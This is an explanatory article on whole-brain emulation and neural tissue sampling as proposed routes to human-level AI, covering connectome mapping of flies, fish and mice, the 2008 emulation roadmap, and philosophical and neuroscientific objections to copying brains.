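# Whole-Brain Emulation and Neural Tissue Sampling as Routes to Human-Level AI

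## What a brain map contains and the two ways to use it

Whole-brain emulation and neural tissue sampling are two proposed ways to use neuroscience to build human-level artificial intelligence, meaning AI that can do the range of intellectual work people do. To emulate a brain, researchers would scan all of it in fine detail and run a working copy on a computer. To sample tissue, they would map small pieces, typically about a cubic millimetre each, infer the general rules by which brains wire themselves and learn, and build AI on those rules. Both approaches need a map of neurons and the connections between them, and they use largely the same microscopes to make it. They differ in how much of the brain the map must cover and in how much researchers must understand before the map is useful.

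Emulation is like copying the weights of a trained artificial neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Someone who loads them into the right software gets a network that behaves like the original, even without knowing why it behaves that way. Tissue sampling is like learning the network's architecture (how many units there are and which connect to which) and its training procedure. This isn't enough to reproduce that particular network, but it is enough to build a new one, larger if need be, and train it on different data.

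The analogy makes both routes look easier than they are. A file of weights is exact, whereas a brain map today shows which neurons connect but gives only indirect evidence of how strongly. Weights are also useless without the code that runs them, so even someone with a perfect map would need to know how each kind of neuron turns its inputs into an output. And while an engineer can look up a network's architecture, researchers who sample tissue have to infer the brain's architecture from brains that have already done much of their learning, in which the effects of the genes and of the animal's life are mixed together.

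### Neurons, synapses and cell types

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the brain. Each one collects input through branching fibres called dendrites and sends output along another fibre, the axon, which also branches and can run a long way. In vertebrates, the signal in the axon is usually a series of spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond. The axon meets its target at a synapse, where the sending side releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, and receptors on the receiving side respond to it. Some synapses excite the receiving neuron, making it more likely to fire, and others inhibit it. Jain and Lichtman (2026) put the number of synapses in a human brain in the trillions in *From Pixels to Minds*, an essay on brain mapping and AI. A single neuron can have synapses with thousands of others.

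Gap junctions also join some neurons directly, so that current passes from cell to cell. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin act more broadly, and Jain and Lichtman point out that they can reconfigure a whole circuit without any structural change that standard microscopy would detect. This makes it harder to predict behaviour from a wiring diagram.

Neurons of the same type share a shape, a pattern of gene activity and a tendency to connect with certain other types. In the fruit fly, the types are regular enough that researchers can find the same ones in different animals. Knowing a neuron's type saves work on both routes. Tissue sampling needs general rules, and a rule about types covers every cell of those types. Someone building an emulation who cannot measure a property of a particular cell can use the value typical of its type.

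A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain, or part of one, and the synapses between them. Mathematically, it is a graph in which each neuron is a node and a line runs from one node to another if the first neuron has synapses onto the second. The number of synapses from one neuron to another is a rough measure of the connection's strength.

### From a living brain to a connectome

The largest complete connectome so far is that of a male fruit fly, published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). It covers the brain, the nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord) and the intact neck between them, so researchers can follow a circuit from the eyes to the legs. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*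 (2026) gives the final count as 166,700 neurons in 11,710 cell types. The fly's brain is about the size of a poppy seed, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

The earlier preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), has slightly lower counts and describes the method in full, so it is a good guide to how the work is done.

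Researchers begin mapping by treating a dead animal's tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure and a stain that makes the cells visible to an electron microscope. Small flaws at this stage can ruin years of later work, so Berg and colleagues examined 44 stained specimens with X-rays and chose the best one.

Laboratories then slice and image the tissue, in either order. Some cut it into sections about a thousandth as thick as a hair, collect them on tape and photograph them one by one. Others image the face of a solid block, remove a thin layer and image the fresh surface. Berg and colleagues used the second method, but a fly's nervous system is too big for their microscopes to handle in one block, so they first cut it with a heated knife into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. Seven microscopes then imaged the slabs over 13 months, with a beam of ions stripping away 8 nanometres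 (8 millionths of a millimetre) at a time. The result was a three-dimensional image of 160 trillion points.

Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, but it can mistakenly split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one. Separate programs look for synapses. In the male fly, they found 46 million sending sites joined to 312 million receiving sites. A little under one in five of the connections they detected were false, and they missed a similar share of the real ones.

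People then correct the tracing, a step called proofreading. This was the most laborious part of the fly project. Twenty-nine trained proofreaders worked on it over three years, an effort that Berg and colleagues estimate at 44 person-years. They attached stray cell bodies to their axons, separated neurons that had been wrongly merged, and joined fragments to the main branches. Finally, they compared whole neurons with others of the same type, which makes missing branches easier to spot. Software is starting to do some of this work. A program trained on the proofreaders' decisions joined about 200,000 small fragments without human checks, at an estimated error rate of about 3 percent, saving roughly four person-years.

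In the last step, annotation, researchers label each neuron with its type, position, probable neurotransmitter and names from earlier studies. They found a match in previous fly maps for 97.5 percent of the neurons.

The list of neurons is nearly complete, with 98.9 percent of the cell nuclei that the software detected belonging to a proofread neuron. But Berg and colleagues traced both ends of only 40.1 percent of the detected connections, or about 125 million of 312 million. Most of the gaps are on the receiving side, where the branches are thin and hard to follow, and the finished dataset still contains 84.6 million loose fragments, most with very few synapses. Two neurons joined by dozens of synapses should still appear connected despite these losses, but a weak connection may vanish. Tissue sampling can tolerate the losses better than emulation can, because an average stays roughly right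 if they are spread evenly. They are not quite even, since some regions of the fly are much better traced than others.

### What the microscopes show and miss

Nearly all existing maps at the level of single synapses come from electron microscopy. Electrons have a far shorter wavelength than visible light, so the images resolve the membranes around the thinnest fibres and the structures inside a synapse. But the images lack chemical information. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent survey of the field, they don't show which neurotransmitter a cell releases, which receptors sit across the synapse, or which ion channels (the pores that govern a cell's electrical behaviour) the cell has and where. These features determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. The maps also often record gap junctions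 incompletely.

Some of the chemistry can be inferred from how cells look. For the male fly, Berg and colleagues trained an image classifier on cells whose neurotransmitter was known from experiments, then used it to predict the neurotransmitter of the other cells from the appearance of their synapses. They marked predictions of serotonin and octopamine "unclear" because they had so little data to check them against.

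In expansion microscopy, researchers embed the tissue in a gel and swell it, which moves the parts of a synapse far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. Because the method uses light, they can attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins and see both the wiring and the labelled proteins in the same tissue. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best versions reach a resolution of about 20 nanometres, enough to trace densely packed neurons in mouse cortex. They also describe early work on protein barcodes, in which each neuron carries its own combination of labels, so software can match up the pieces of a neuron whose trace is broken without a proofreader.

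Expansion microscopy reveals only the molecules that researchers have chosen to label. The labels also have to get into the tissue, and the worm's outer layer often keeps them out. Light microscopes have imaged entire mouse brains orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopes could, but the systems that did this had lower resolution than those used in the 20-nanometre work.

Laboratories can combine the two methods. *Fish1* (2025), a dataset from a seven-day-old zebrafish, pairs electron microscope images of the brain and upper spinal cord with light microscope images that mark more than 40,000 neurons as excitatory or inhibitory.

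Neither kind of microscope can record what the neurons were doing, because the tissue is dead. Researchers have to record activity beforehand, ideally in the same animal. A team at Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and Google recorded brain activity in another young zebrafish while it behaved, then mapped its brain and aligned the two datasets. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes the result as the first whole-brain connectome of a vertebrate.

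### How far the maps have got

Most brain-mapping research focuses on a few species. The neuron counts and volumes below come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), with the 2026 fly added.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume | State of the map in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | Complete, with about ten datasets from different individuals |
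| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | Whole brain imaged and traced by software; proofreading unfinished |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 in the brain; 166,700 with the nerve cord | 0.04 mm³ (brain) | Complete female brain (2024); complete male brain and nerve cord (2026) |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, partly proofread |
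| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain, barely proofread |

The female fly in the table is the work of FlyWire, a consortium that published 139,255 proofread neurons in October 2024.

Nobody has yet produced a connectome of a whole mouse brain. Jain and Lichtman wrote in 2026 that many laboratories were still working out how to get one, and in September 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology named the mouse as a future target, with humans to follow "eventually". The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses. Projects under way in 2025 aimed to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain. A mouse brain has roughly 8,000 times the volume of the tissue in the male fly map, and a human brain has about 3,000 times the volume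 of a mouse brain. The price per neuron has fallen steeply since the first worm map, but it must fall much further before mapping those volumes looks affordable.

Emulating a mammal requires a map that may be decades away, while the sampling route needs cubic-millimetre samples, which already exist for mouse and human. These samples are still rough. By the time of the 2025 survey, researchers had fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons they identified in the human sample.

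### Simulation and emulation

Following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between "simulation" and "emulation", which people often use interchangeably. A simulation matches the outputs of the system it models, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but may produce them in a different way. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causes that produced them in the original system, at a chosen level of biological detail.

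Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Max Schons, who led the survey, made the same distinction for the Allen Institute in May 2026. Schons said that large language models are in a sense "brain simulators", because they replicate some human behaviour, but that they do not process information with the brain's architecture.

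The phrase "at a chosen level" leaves the amount of detail open. One researcher might model every neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, another might model the ion channels along each branch, and both could call the result an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore set a minimum. The model must include nearly all the neurons, rest on an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish cell types, treat each neuron as at least a point that fires, and run on the timescale of spikes. In the report, the threshold for "whole brain" is 90 percent of the neurons; in the web edition, it is 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, because its fidelity to the real brain is measured separately.

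The web edition's list of minimum requirements does not include learning, so a model could meet every requirement with connection strengths that never change. Such an emulation could react to what it senses and might retrieve what the original brain had learned, but it could not learn anything new. That may be good enough for science, but it falls short as a route to human-level AI because so much of what people can do depends on continuing to learn.

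### Wiring rules and learning rules

A wiring rule is a general statement about which neurons connect. For example, cells of one type might form synapses with a second type and avoid a third, or two neurons might be more likely to connect if they lie close together or respond to similar things. Jain and Lichtman write of the "grammatical rules" of neural wiring and propose a test for whether anyone has found them. An AI model that has learned the rules should be able to generate artificial connectomes that are statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

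A learning rule determines how experience changes the connections. In one well-known example, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed. In the earlier analogy, wiring rules are the architecture and learning rules are part of the training procedure.

A wiring rule is easier to get from a map than a learning rule. Researchers can estimate a wiring rule from a single connectome by counting which neurons connect to which. A learning rule describes change over time, and a connectome records the brain only at the moment of death. Comparing brains of different ages helps, and researchers have mapped worms at five stages of development. But mapping kills the animal, so the younger and older worms are always different individuals, and some of the differences between them have nothing to do with learning. Such differences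 are large in worms. Zanichelli and colleagues cite findings that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between individuals of the same age. Recordings of activity in an animal before its death, as in the zebrafish project, provide some of the missing information about change over time, but not all of it.

Both routes need learning rules. Tissue sampling that yielded only wiring rules would give engineers an architecture but no way to train it, and an emulation without learning rules could not learn anything new.

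There are four main positions on whether and how to use brain data to build human-level AI. The first is to copy a whole brain, because a sufficiently accurate copy should think as the original did even if nobody understands how. The second is to sample tissue, expecting brains to be regular enough that a few small volumes will reveal rules that hold throughout. The third builds on the researcher Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem, such as the cortex, and a mostly innate steering subsystem, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. It would map the steering circuits first, because they supply the drives and rewards that guide what the rest of the brain learns. The fourth is that AI needs no brain data, because engineers can reach human-level AI by improving existing methods.

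## The case for copying a whole brain

Most arguments about emulation go back to a two-day workshop in May 2007, when the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University asked experts in neuroscience, microscopy and computing what it would take to copy a brain into a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They called it a first draft and stressed that much of it was speculative, but supporters and critics still start from it.

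### Scan, translate, simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three steps. The first is to scan the brain, which they expected would destroy it, as today's mapping methods do. The workshop's consensus was that each point in the image should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The scan would also have to reveal how the parts work, including how strong each synapse is, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not know how much of that could be inferred from shape alone.

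A scan of dead tissue misses anything the brain was holding only as ongoing activity, such as a phone number the person had just heard, so the copy would probably not remember the time just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt it would lose much more, because people have recovered from comas, and from near-drownings in cold water during which brain activity temporarily stopped.

The second step is to translate the images into a model. Software turns the images into a connectome, as in existing mapping projects, and estimates each model neuron's parameters. Researchers then add equations for how each kind of component changes over time.

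In the third step, a computer runs the equations. The brain model also needs a body and an environment, both of which can be simulated. Its motor signals move the body, and the resulting sights, sounds and contacts return to the model as nerve signals. A robot could replace the simulated body. A short test might need very little of this, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. They thought the video game engines of 2008 were good enough for testing, though a human emulation would probably find such a world confining.

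Some learning takes place in the spinal cord, so a copied brain attached to a generic cord might spend months of subjective time relearning how to move. Scanning the original cord as well would add little work, because it has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

### Levels of detail and criteria for success

John Fiala, a workshop participant, proposed a series of levels to describe how detailed a model is. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it as follows. From level 5 down, each level includes everything in the one before.

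| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in general terms, as in early AI programs |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Single neurons that fire spikes, and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations, voltages and currents |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each part of a cell |
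| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes |
| 9 | The location of those complexes within the cell |
| 10 | The random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

A more detailed level of emulation requires less understanding of the brain but more computing power. At level 1, the modeller must know what each part of the brain computes. At level 10, the physics is familiar, but the computer must track about 10²⁵ molecules.

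In an informal poll, most participants put the level needed for emulation between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The poll shows what well-informed people expected in 2007, but it is weak evidence about the brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom also set out six criteria for success. The first two require a list of parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines them. The third requires brain activity typical of the species, such as a pattern of deep sleep, and the fourth requires the full range of human behaviour and learning ability. The fifth requires the model to resemble one particular brain more than any other and to keep most of that brain's memories and skills. The sixth has three parts: whether the copy can fill a social role such as a normal human job (6a), whether it is conscious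 (6b), and whether it is the same person as the original (6c). Sandberg and Bostrom mostly left the sixth aside as too poorly understood.

For human-level AI, an emulation must meet the fourth criterion but not the fifth, since it doesn't have to resemble anyone in particular. The fourth criterion includes learning, so an emulation whose connection strengths never change would fail it. Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* likewise argues that any viable emulation must include changes in wiring caused by activity. That standard is stricter than the minimum definition in the survey Schons co-wrote.

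### Why a copy might work without being understood

The central argument for emulation has five premises:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and its activity produces general intelligence.
2. A computer can calculate everything the brain does that affects behaviour.
3. At some scale between atoms and the whole brain, the finer details stop mattering individually, so a model can replace them with a summary.
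4. Researchers can measure the brain's parts at that scale and learn how each kind of part behaves.
5. A model with the right parts, connected in the right way, will do what the brain does even if nobody knows why it works.

If all five are true, a good enough copy of a human brain would have human intelligence.

The first premise is the least controversial. People sometimes object to the second on the grounds that brains are analogue, random or quantum. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that a digital model can represent a continuous signal more finely than the brain's own noise, that a random number generator can supply the randomness, and that there is no evidence that quantum effects play an important part in intelligence. Brains may also be chaotic, in which case a copy would soon diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this and require only that the copy behave as the original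 might have done under the same noise.

The third premise, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, is much less secure. A programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing its logic and ignoring the exact currents in its circuits, because small variations in current don't turn a 0 into a 1. In a turbulent fluid, however, small-scale motion keeps altering large-scale motion, so a summary of the small-scale motion isn't enough. Sandberg and Bostrom did not know which case the brain resembles. They cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. They say whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable scale exists.

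The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the physical variables that carry signals should be well insulated from everything else going on in the cells. Byrnes (2023) quotes the passage in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Artificial ears and eyes already work without copying every detail of the originals. The argument is sensible, but these are easy examples, because engineers knew what an ear was for before they built a substitute, and the substitute passes its output to a living brain that can adapt to it. Hanson's timetable is also very loose, since he predicts only that people will understand in detail how brain cells handle signals "within a millennium at the most".

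In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a discussion with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the researcher known as Davidad argues more specifically that a brain scan can ignore most of what is inside the cell. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster, too fast for chemicals to diffuse much further than across a synapse. All other fast signalling must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes. Thinking therefore depends on membranes and synapses. The scan would still have to measure the proteins in the membranes, and Davidad thought there was about a 70 percent chance that this would block his uploading plan.

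Commenters objected that an argument from reaction times applies only to what people do in seconds, while much of what makes people useful, such as mastering a new subject, takes weeks and alters synapses. Davidad replied that copies made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. So the argument from reaction times supports, at best, an emulation that can't learn, which doesn't meet the fourth criterion.

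For the fifth premise, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between knowing how a piece of brain is organised and knowing why. Suppose that oscillations help the brain combine the features of an object into one perception, and that they arise from the properties of neurons. A correct model of the neurons will then oscillate too, even if its programmers don't know that brains do this. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that researchers would still have to understand the components, and would need some idea of higher-level function to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

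### What else attracts people to emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI as a research goal because it had a well-defined target that might be reached by extending existing technology, whereas nobody could say how far AI was from success. That contrast has faded, as AI developers now routinely compare their systems with skilled people, while Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard tests among the main problems facing brain emulation.

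A second attraction is that a copied person would have human values. Participants in the Davidad discussion suggested that people might have better reason to trust an emulated person than a large language model, because they already know roughly how human minds work and go wrong. Developers could then run copies of AI safety researchers at high speed. The benefit depends on who is copied and how well. One commenter doubted that many people would volunteer for a destructive scan, and thought that those who did would be unusual and possibly dangerous. Schons took up brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI, but is now less certain that it would help, given how fast AI is progressing.

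Emulation could also preserve or multiply a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom mention backup copies and "digital immortality", and cite Hanson's work on how brains that can be copied like software might transform the economy. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who took part in the 2007 workshop, is interested in preserving brains until they can be scanned. An interview reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation covers, among other topics, a method that fixes the brain chemically before storing it at low temperature. Copying a particular person requires meeting at least the fifth criterion, which is more than human-level AI requires.

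The neuroscientist Randal Koene, another workshop participant, proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000. His aim is more medical. Danaylov (2011), in *Randal Koene*, describes that aim as emulating brain circuits in enough detail to make prostheses for individual patients. MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014) also emphasises neural interfaces and the "precise functional reconstruction of neural tissue". Such prostheses could succeed even if nobody ever emulated a whole brain. Koene also founded Carboncopies, where a group aims to publish a revised version of the 2008 roadmap.

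### The present strategy: small animals first

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would begin with the roundworm, larval zebrafish and fruit fly, which are small enough to study thoroughly. They would collect data on activity, wiring and molecules from the same individual animals. They could then test which details a faithful emulation needs before anyone pays to collect them from a mammal.

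Sandberg and Bostrom had already described how such an experiment might work. Researchers would build the most detailed model they could, then simplify it step by step until its behaviour changed noticeably. Any detail they had removed before that point would be unnecessary, at least for that system and the behaviour they had checked.

Meanwhile, other groups would develop the technology for mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues want cheaper mapping, computers less constrained by memory and by the links between processors, and ways to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure. This inference is essential because mapping large brains is becoming feasible much faster than recording every neuron in them. Researchers would have to learn how structure relates to function where they can measure both, then apply that knowledge where they can see only structure.

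The 2008 roadmap follows a similar order, starting with a worm and moving to an invertebrate that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human. This lets supporters find mistakes cheaply. But it works only if lessons from small brains carry over to large ones, and Thiergart was unsure how reliably they would.

Schons thinks the first emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, and finds it plausible that people reading the essay today will live to see a human emulation. Existing models of whole fly and worm nervous systems reproduce only particular behaviours. Schons compares the current stage to modelling how a bird flaps its wings in a constant wind, with no obstacles and no other movements.

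Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly towards brain emulation. They think start-ups and research organisations set up for a single project may suit the large engineering tasks better than university laboratories. Eon Systems is one company pursuing emulation.

### Mandelbaum's doubts about the copy's mind

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum questions whether an emulation would have the kind of mind its makers want. Mandelbaum grants for the sake of argument that the mind is physical, and regards the need for a simulated body as a minor obstacle. Mandelbaum's main worry is that a wiring diagram leaves out finer details that matter to psychology. Neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse in the roundworm. In people, a drug can bring on sleep or hallucinations, probably without changing any connections.

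Mandelbaum concludes that supporters of emulation face a dilemma. They can say that the mind depends on what happens below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below, but then they need more data and understanding than they hoped. If they have to copy the brain molecule for molecule, emulation is much further away than 2064, the date by which Sandberg had estimated a 50 percent chance of success. Alternatively, they can accept the biological theory of consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block defends and which holds that conscious experience requires the particular biological machinery found in brains. On that view, a copy running on an ordinary computer would feel nothing.

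One of Block's arguments draws on an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. People briefly saw twelve letters in three rows of four, and could name only three or four of them. But when a cue told them which row to report after the letters had disappeared, they could name three or four letters from whichever row it was, which suggests that they had seen all twelve. Block infers that people experience more than they can report, and therefore that being available for report can't be what makes an experience conscious. This counts against theories that define consciousness by what a mental state does, which a computer could in principle reproduce. Other philosophers dispute the inference. Mandelbaum doesn't claim that the biological theory is true, only that nobody has ruled it out.

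Mandelbaum argues that even developers who just want intelligent software should care whether it is conscious, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. A copy without feelings might have no desires, and so no reason to do anything. It might not have beliefs either, if part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to produce action. The developers would then have "giant calculators" that they did not understand or know how to control.

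The point about wiring is correct, but Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed to copy the wiring alone. Most workshop participants expected to need something between levels 4 and 6, and levels 5 and 6 include ion channels and neurotransmitter concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom also rated it "very likely" that an emulation would need neuromodulators not yet discovered. Their summary table lists the resulting implementation problems as "minor", but elsewhere they describe modelling all these interactions as "a sizeable challenge". Still, there are many possible levels of detail between a wiring diagram and a copy of every molecule, and Mandelbaum gives no strong reason to expect that the necessary level is close to the molecular end.

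The argument about motivation is weaker. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation could meet every criterion up to 6a, doing a human job, without any strong assumption about the nature of mind. When a hungry person reaches for food, physical events in the brain move the arm. If a model reproduces those events, the simulated arm will move too, whether or not the model feels anything. If consciousness depends on biological machinery that changes how neurons behave, a model without that machinery will behave incorrectly, which researchers could in principle detect. Mandelbaum's critique is a much bigger problem for people who hope to survive as a copy, because they need more than correct behaviour.

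### Byrnes's objection: which details matter?

Steven Byrnes thinks emulation is possible but doubts that anyone can achieve it without understanding the brain. He imagines two kinds of source code for an emulation. One is an enormous list of neurons and their properties and connections, with no indication of what they are for. The other resembles ordinary machine-learning software, with recognisable learning algorithms into which programmers load the memories and desires of the person they scanned. He is optimistic only about the second. Both begin with a map of a human brain, which he wants researchers to make.

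When a model behaves incorrectly, researchers who know what the circuit does can work out whether a missing property is important, then measure it or find a substitute. Without that knowledge, they can see only that the model doesn't match the circuit, which could be due to anything nobody measured. Even when the match is good, it's hard to judge whether the model is close enough without knowing what each component is supposed to do.

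Byrnes gives eight examples, including how mammals release milk. During suckling, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin. This behaviour is easy to describe, but reproducing it from the properties of the cells took Gareth Leng's group and others decades, even though the neurons were unusually accessible and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain. Their 2008 model includes two processes that a standard wiring diagram would not show: dendrites release chemicals as well as receiving signals, and some of those chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing synapses.

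Another example is that animals learn to avoid a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in 2015. A new taste starts two molecular processes in neurons of the insular cortex, one ending after about three hours and the other after about eight. Researchers who test such a neuron assuming that only the past few seconds affect its response may be unable to make sense of their data. This is also a problem for Davidad's argument from speed, since slow chemistry inside a cell can determine how the cell responds later.

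Supporters of copying might answer that the brain has only a few kinds of component, arranged into a huge variety of circuits, so the components are easier to study than the circuits. Byrnes suspects that there are about as many kinds of component as kinds of circuit. Some components are very odd, such as synapses in the thalamus that join three neurons instead of two. He argues that the number of distinct circuits can't exceed the low thousands, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify them and build the rest of the body. But the same genes also have to specify the components, so this limit doesn't favour either approach.

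Sandberg and Bostrom's best reply is that experiments can identify the necessary details. Researchers can emulate a small piece of tissue at several levels of detail, compare each version with the real tissue, and keep the coarsest one that works. They need to know how the tissue responds to stimulation, but not what it is for. This is a good answer for a worm or a fly, but it is less convincing for the human brain, where researchers can record far less. The human brain may also depend on mechanisms that small animals lack, and experiments on those animals would miss them, just as experiments on fruit flies would have missed the milk reflex.

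A related worry in the Davidad discussion is that researchers might keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fit the data well. Sandberg suggested a partial safeguard, the "neural pretty printer". Researchers would convert an artificial network whose computation they already know into a realistic piece of virtual brain tissue, generate fake scans of it, and check whether their software recovered the original network. This would expose errors in reconstruction, but it couldn't reveal a biological mechanism that nobody had thought to include.

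A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed avoiding the problem by recording a mouse's behaviour in great detail and training an artificial network to reproduce it. But the result would be a simulation and, like the language model trained on a diary, it might fail in any situation that nobody had recorded.

If Byrnes is right, emulation loses its main shortcut. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he predicts that people would use the understanding needed for emulation to build brain-like AI first. He would prefer to be wrong, because an emulation that nobody understood would be hard to modify, whether by enlarging its cortex or by replacing its drives with a wish to maximise a company's share price.

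Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap describes a test relevant to this dispute. Researchers would train an animal such as a snail or an insect, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation retained what the animal had learned. Success would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view, provided the researchers had built the emulation from the scan and general facts about the cells, without tuning it to give the trained response. If the test failed, they would have to work out what was missing, which Byrnes expects to be very hard unless they understand what the circuits do.

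## The case for sampling tissue to find general wiring rules

Byrnes thinks researchers will have to understand the brain before they can copy one. People who favour tissue sampling agree, but they think they can get that understanding from far less data. If the brain repeats the same designs, scanning a few cubic millimetres may be enough.

Jacob Vogelstein made this argument in 2015 in *New funding opportunity*, which invited scientists to apply for money from IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. Many theories hold that the brain processes sights, sounds and smells in stages, each in its own region of cortex. Most of these theories also assume that the stages largely share the same ways of representing and transforming information and the same learning rules. If so, researchers should be able to work out the whole process by studying "a small fraction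 of the entire cortex". Vogelstein added that the fraction has to be well chosen and that the argument may hold only within a single sense, such as vision.

### Cortical uniformity

The argument depends mainly on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which people use for seeing, speaking, reasoning and planning. Almost all of it has the same six layers of cells. In the late 1970s the neuroscientists Otto Creutzfeldt and Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it also repeats one basic circuit, and that whether an area handles vision or hearing depends on its connections rather than its internal workings. This idea is called cortical uniformity, and the repeated circuit is called the canonical microcircuit. The technology entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins later did much to revive the idea.

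Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, defends a moderate version of cortical uniformity. On this view, the neocortex is general-purpose tissue that processes visual information if it receives it and controls movement if it connects to the motor pathways. Areas can still differ in their settings, such as the density of one type of neuron, much as engineers choose different settings for the same learning algorithm. The genome also fixes a rough plan of which areas connect. Byrnes now warns that the post contains mistakes he made while teaching himself neuroscience, but he still thinks the cortex is fairly uniform.

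The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which Mriganka Sur and collaborators rerouted visual signals in developing animals to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. This area became able to process visual stimuli. Anatomists have also found repeating structures. In 2017, Toshihiko Hosoya's group at the Japanese institute RIKEN described regular arrays of tiny columns of cells. Hosoya writes in TheScienceBreaker that understanding just one of these modules could greatly improve our grasp of the whole brain.

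Uniformity across species would help too, because mice are much easier to study than people. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, notes that the neocortex already had its basic organisation when the first placental mammals appeared, about 100 million years ago. He sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse brain lacks. If he is right, a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex could tell engineers a good deal about human intelligence.

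### What the areas might have in common

In April 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone whether the brain might do most of its important work with a small number of basic algorithms. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone calls this an open question and "definitely not a crazy idea". He also separates three claims that people often treat as one. The right-hand column of the table below adds what each claim would mean for sampling.

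| What cortical areas share | What this means | What a sample from one area would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A common computation | Every area processes its inputs with the same algorithm from moment to moment | Nearly the whole design |
| A common learning rule | Experience and training signals shape every area in the same way, but the finished circuits may do very different things | The learning rule, if researchers can infer it from wiring, but not what other areas compute |
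| A common communication interface | Areas exchange signals in the same format, but each may have its own circuits and learning rules | The format, and the workings of that one area |

Marblestone finds the common computation least plausible and the common interface most plausible. This is a problem for anyone hoping to rely on a single sample, because the most likely kind of uniformity is also the least useful. The middle option, a common learning rule, would still be very valuable. Engineers train artificial networks to do very different things, usually with the same learning rule, backpropagation, which works backwards from the network's errors to adjust each connection.

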